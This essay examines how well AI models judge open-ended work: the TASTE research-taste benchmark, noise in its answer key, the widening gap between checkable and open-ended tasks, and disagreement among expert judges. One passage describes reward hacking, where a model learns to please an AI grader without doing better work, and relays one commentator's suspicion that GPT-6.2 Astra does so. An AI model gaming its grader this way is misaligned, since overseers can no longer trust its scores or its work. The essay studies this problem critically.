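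Human performance was hard to measure because for many pairs no second researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance by taking a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed that proposal with the person whose choice served as the answer. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Noise in the answer key explains little of the model's disadvantage. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

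p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77,

which makes p about 87%. Even a perfect judge would match the answer key only 87% of the time. By the same reasoning, a model that matches it 60% of the time picks the better proposal about 64% of the time, far less often than the researchers do.

This calculation assumes that the researchers' mistakes are unrelated. If they share a mistaken preference, a model with better judgement would lose marks for disagreeing with them. But the models also made errors that better judgement can't explain. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When two proposals answered the same research question, models paid too much attention to how closely each one answered it, despite instructions not to.

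Fable 5 showed some signs of progress. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But with 92 pairs in total, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance even though they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

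One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* thought the test underestimated both the researchers and Fable 5. By this reader's count, the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Better conditions might raise both scores, but the test can't show whether the gap between them would shrink.

### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

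Kapoor and colleagues think results like these fit a wider pattern. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, and progress on those tasks has been rapid. But when Kapoor and colleagues had agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. METR found a similar weakness in November, when models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did, according to Newsroom America.

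Reinforcement learning needs a score, which is easy to get for a program but not for a research direction. Developers can use another model as the grader, but this can lead to reward hacking, where the model being trained learns to get high ratings without doing better work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. He says it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is only one commentator's impression.

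The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can grow even while a model improves quickly at both. If its success rate rises from 20% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 40% on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 10 points to 50, although the model now succeeds four times as often at open-ended work. The sceptical argument depends more on whether open-ended performance stops improving below the level of the best experts than on whether it improves more slowly than performance in mathematics.

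Automatic tests can show whether a program works, but not whether another programmer can understand and extend it. Models have become useful on large projects where this matters, so some skill seems to carry over from the parts of a job that can be checked to the parts that can't. The carryover is incomplete, since maintainers would still reject many solutions that pass the tests.

Human experts face the same shortage of feedback. The best of them may therefore be far from the best possible performance, as Leech's comparison with Go suggested, and so easier to surpass than the best mathematicians. An AI could gain a good deal just by considering more evidence and applying the same standards to every case. This is a serious reply to Kapoor and colleagues, but the shortage of feedback also makes it hard to test.

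There is good evidence that a gap exists in late 2026, but much less that it is growing. Few researchers have given the same open-ended test to successive models. Baig and colleagues tested models released over most of a year, but nearly all the models scored too close to chance to reveal a trend. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly, which should provide better evidence of whether the gap is growing.

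### When experts disagree about what is good

In the TASTE study, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time before discussion, hardly better than a coin toss. After discussion, and counting only strongly confident preferences, agreement rose to 68%. Some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which more careful reading can fix. Others were about how well a technique would work, which someone could in principle test.

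Neither remedy helps when people want different things. One critic may value restraint in a novel while another values invention. They can read the same book with equal care, agree about what it contains and still disagree about how good it is. Judges who read a legal opinion may likewise disagree about whether predictability matters more than fairness in that case.

A majority vote doesn't always resolve this. Suppose three critics rank novels A, B and C:

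| Critic | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. For each novel, a majority prefers another. If a different novelist wrote each book, majority vote gives "better than the best novelist" no definite meaning.

The claim that an AI's work is the best can still have a definite meaning if every judge must agree. If Anna, Ben and Carla all prefer an AI's novel to novels A, B and C without knowing who wrote which, the AI's novel is the best of the four by each judge's standard. The claim also has a definite meaning if people agree on a standard in advance, such as which of two legal briefs makes fewer false statements about earlier cases. But the narrower the standard, the less people can learn from it about who is the better lawyer.

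Work can be judged by a later outcome instead of by a panel, but the chosen outcome then becomes the standard. *TastyBench* measures models' research taste by how well they predict how quickly papers collect citations. Leading models did badly, and the paper concludes that they don't have superhuman research taste. It also suggests that citations are a flawed measure. A paper can collect citations quickly because its topic is fashionable, so a model could get the top score by predicting what other researchers will like.

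Disagreement about standards limits what either side of the dispute over AI can show. If there is no definite best human novelist, nobody can show that AI has surpassed the best human novelist or that it must fall short. Some comparisons are still clear. If every critic ranks an AI's novels last, the AI is a worse novelist than the human writers, even if the critics disagree about what makes a novel good.
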